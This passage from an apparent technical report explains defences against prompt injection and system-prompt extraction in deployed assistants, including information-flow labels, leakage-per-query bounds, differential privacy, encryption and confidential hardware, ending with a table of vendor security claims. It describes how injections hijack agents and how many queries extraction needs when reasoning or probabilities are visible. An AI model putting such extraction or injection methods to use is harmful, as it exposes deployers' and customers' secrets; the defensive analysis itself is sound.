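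Enforcement still reduces how many tasks agents complete, even with newer models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested a design called ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. All four resisted every attack in the benchmark without enforcement, so the researchers simulated the worst case by making compromised parts of the agent obey the attacker. In that simulation, enforcement reduced successful injections from about 30% to none, but it also reduced completed tasks from 73% to 44%. CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks as ELBA when both enforced their policies.

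Much of the loss comes from labels that spread too far. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet work out which inputs shaped a model's output, so the output has to carry the restrictions of every input. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated thousands of tasks to test whether arranging agents differently would reduce the spread. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents and letting agents communicate directly both reduced it, but no arrangement stopped it. They conclude that systems also need *declassification*, a controlled way to lift a label. What can leak then depends on how declassification is designed.

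Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature for developers in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's results as trusted and public. A missing label on the memo store would therefore remove the protection without an error message.

Even with perfect labels, FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which covers direct copying of data. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the text that led to those calls. The guarantee also does not cover timing. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover such indirect flows, but it would have blocked almost any public action after the agent had read private data.

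FIDES also doesn't hide a system prompt from its user. Its threat model treats user messages and system messages as trusted and public, and by default it doesn't check replies to the user. If the retailer labeled the prompt "staff only" and treated each chat reply as a message to an outsider, FIDES would block every reply, because every reply depends on the prompt.

### Counting bits

FIDES can also make limited exceptions. If the second model may answer only yes or no, its answer carries at most one bit of information, and a policy can allow that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests extending this with labels that measure how much information an output carries about its inputs.

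Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as a channel through which information escapes. Let T be the fact the attacker wants and Z what the attacker sees after one query. The leakage per query is the *mutual information*

I(Z;T) = average of log2 [ P(z, t) / (P(z) × P(t)) ]

If Z and T are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and the leakage is zero. If Z rules out half of the equally likely possibilities, the leakage is one bit.

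An attacker who wants to be certain has to collect as many bits as the secret contains. If each query leaks at most 0.5 bit, a random 128-bit key needs at least 128 / 0.5 = 256 queries, and a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false needs at least two. A compensation limit somewhere between £1 and £100 contains about 6.6 bits and needs at least 14. For an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong about a secret with K possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin give

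N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log2 K − 1) / I(Z;T)

Allowing a 10% chance of error lowers the minimum for the key to 229 queries. The better-known formula, N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I(Z;T), is not a safe general rule. If an assistant truthfully answers a yes-or-no question, it leaks one bit and the attacker is certain after one query, but the formula would require seven queries for a 1% chance of error.

The researchers tested seven models but say they used two of them only for jailbreaks. When attacks adapted to the replies, the number of queries needed was almost inversely proportional to the estimated leakage, so twice the leakage meant about half the queries. Attacks that couldn't adapt didn't follow this pattern. Across the study's three kinds of attack, attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer, about 100 when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's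 reasoning. Hiding the probabilities and the reasoning is therefore a simple precaution.

These estimates can't guarantee confidentiality because the method gives only a lower bound on leakage. The true rate may be higher, and an attacker may need fewer queries than the estimated minimum. In the experiments, T recorded whether the attack had succeeded, so the estimated bits measure information about that outcome rather than bits of the hidden prompt.

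A more basic problem is that a measured average doesn't limit what a single answer can reveal. If 255 answers reveal nothing and one prints the whole 128-bit key, the average is 0.5 bit per query, and the revealing answer might be the first. A minimum number of queries protects the key only if something outside the model limits how much information every answer can carry. For example, the retailer's software could replace whatever the model writes with one of 16 prepared replies. Each reply would then carry at most log2 16 = 4 bits, so extracting the key would take at least 32 queries whatever the customer typed, provided that response times revealed nothing more. But two such replies could reveal the compensation limit. Capacity limits are useful for long random keys, which shouldn't be in the context anyway, but do little to protect short facts.

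### Differential privacy for training data and examples

For fine-tuning data, differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single customer email. For any set S of models that the training might produce,

P(trained model in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(trained model in S | D′) + δ

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) calls ε the privacy budget and describes δ as the likelihood that the guarantee fails. With ε = 1, the probability of any attack outcome is at most about 2.7 times what it would have been if the model had been trained without the email, plus δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and adding random noise. The guarantee holds against any optimized query, and even against someone who steals the weights.

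Differential privacy protects the person whose record is in the training data, and the strength of that protection depends on what counts as one record. If a record is one email, removing it changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For a customer's address that appears in six emails, the bound grows to e^(6ε), which is about 403 when ε = 1. The guarantee doesn't cover the retailer's own secrets. If thousands of emails mention a £40 payment, removing one of them changes almost nothing, and the model can learn the limit from the rest.

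Strong privacy settings often make the model noticeably worse. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) reports that weak settings, such as ε = 8, have stopped extraction in practice. But the formal bound at ε = 8 involves a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, which is too loose to guarantee much, so a developer who uses that setting is relying on the measured result.

The same idea can apply to examples or documents in a prompt. *InvisibleInk* (2025) describes the aim as producing answers that look statistically alike whether or not any single sensitive item was in the context. *DP-Fusion* (2025) formally defines this kind of guarantee for a model that is already trained. Longer answers are harder to protect because every token can reveal a little more. Under the simplest accounting, a budget of 0.1 per token adds up to ε = 10 over a 100-token answer, which allows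 one item to change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

Other methods add noise to the prompt itself. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that the noise could replace a medicine's name with that of another, similar drug. Language also has no standard unit of sensitive information, so it is unclear what the guarantee should count as one item.

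A guarantee of this kind works best when no single item matters much, as with one example among hundreds, but a system prompt is meant to shape every answer. Suppose the retailer wants a single answer to hide whether the limit is £40 or £60, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and a customer asks for £50. With a £40 limit, the assistant should almost never agree, but suppose it does so by mistake 1% of the time. With a £60 limit, it should agree, but the guarantee would restrict it to agreeing at most 2.7% of the time, so it can keep the limit private only by mostly ignoring it.

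### Protecting the secret part of a record

Zhao and colleagues proposed a narrower guarantee for training data. It requires a model trained on the real text to be nearly indistinguishable, in the same sense of ε and δ, from one trained on the same text with the secret replaced by a generic mask. In the sentence "My order number is 48213", the guarantee protects the number but not the fact that someone gave an order number. They call this protection "relative, rather than absolute" because it compares the risk with the risk if the secret had been masked.

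Their method removes duplicate sentences and masks the secrets that a detector finds. It then trains normally on text that seems harmless and with differential privacy on the rest. The mask does much of the work. If the detector misses a share γ of the secrets, the budget falls to

new ε = ln(1 + γ × (e^ε − 1))

If ε = 1 and the detector misses one secret in ten, the new ε is about 0.16, averaged over secrets of a given type. For a particular order number that the detector missed, ε is still 1. The formula also assumes that the developer knows the miss rate and that every missed secret ends up in the differentially private part of the training. A perfect detector would make ε zero, which is equivalent to the secret being absent.

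In tests on two collections of customer dialogues, a GPT-2 model trained this way predicted text almost as well as one trained without protection, and attacks on planted canaries found practically nothing. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this result is weak evidence of how much prediction quality a current model would lose.

### Encryption and confidential computing

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system that encrypts each user's passages and embeddings before storing them. When a user asks a question, the software checks the user's identity, decrypts that user's documents and searches them together with the public ones. The security proof covers an attacker who sees only the stored data. It assumes that the encryption is sound and that trusted hardware, an isolated part of the processor, protects the keys while the system runs.

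This encryption would stop the thief who copies the retailer's search index, because the thief would have no readable embeddings to invert. It wouldn't stop an authorized user, because the decrypted passages reach the model as ordinary text. If another company hosts the model, that company receives them too. Zhou and colleagues report 0% leakage for ten attacks on four collections, and explain that the private documents were completely isolated from the public ones. The result therefore shows that the separation worked, but it doesn't show that the model would withstand a user who passed the identity check.

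*Confidential computing* uses similar hardware to run the model itself. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, which hides prompts and answers from the cloud company and produces exactly the same output as the original model. This preserves quality, but any message that extracts a system prompt from the original model will also extract it from the protected one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* that running models in trusted hardware adds delay, which their method reduces but doesn't remove. The guarantee also depends on how a company builds its service. The intruder at NEAR AI, for example, could have watched requests in the company's confidential mode.

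### Claims a vendor can and cannot support

A buyer should ask which secret a claim covers, whom it keeps out and what enforces it. The bicycle retailer might hear these claims from companies that want to sell it an assistant:

| Claim | Can the vendor support it? |
|---|---|
| "Customers cannot extract your internal memos through the assistant." | Yes, if the software checks permissions before it searches and no copy or summary of a memo is anywhere customers can reach |
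| "The model cannot reveal your payment key." | Yes, if only the payment tool holds the key and the tool never returns it |
| "Hidden instructions in an email cannot make the assistant send private files to outsiders." | Yes for direct copying, if every source has the right label, the policy covers every way of sending data, and no person approves an exception |
| "Our fine-tuning is differentially private." | Only with ε, δ and the unit, such as one email or one customer |
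| "An attacker would need at least 256 queries." | Only if software limits the information in every answer |
| "We run the model in confidential hardware, so nobody can steal your prompt." | No, because the hardware keeps out the host, not the customer |
| "Nobody can extract your system prompt." | No, if the model reads the prompt and answers freely |
| "Our testers made 6,000 attempts and all of them failed, so your data is safe." | No, because the result applies only to attempts like those |

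For the £40 limit, an honest vendor could offer a measured extraction rate and guarantee only that the payment system will reject any refund above £40.
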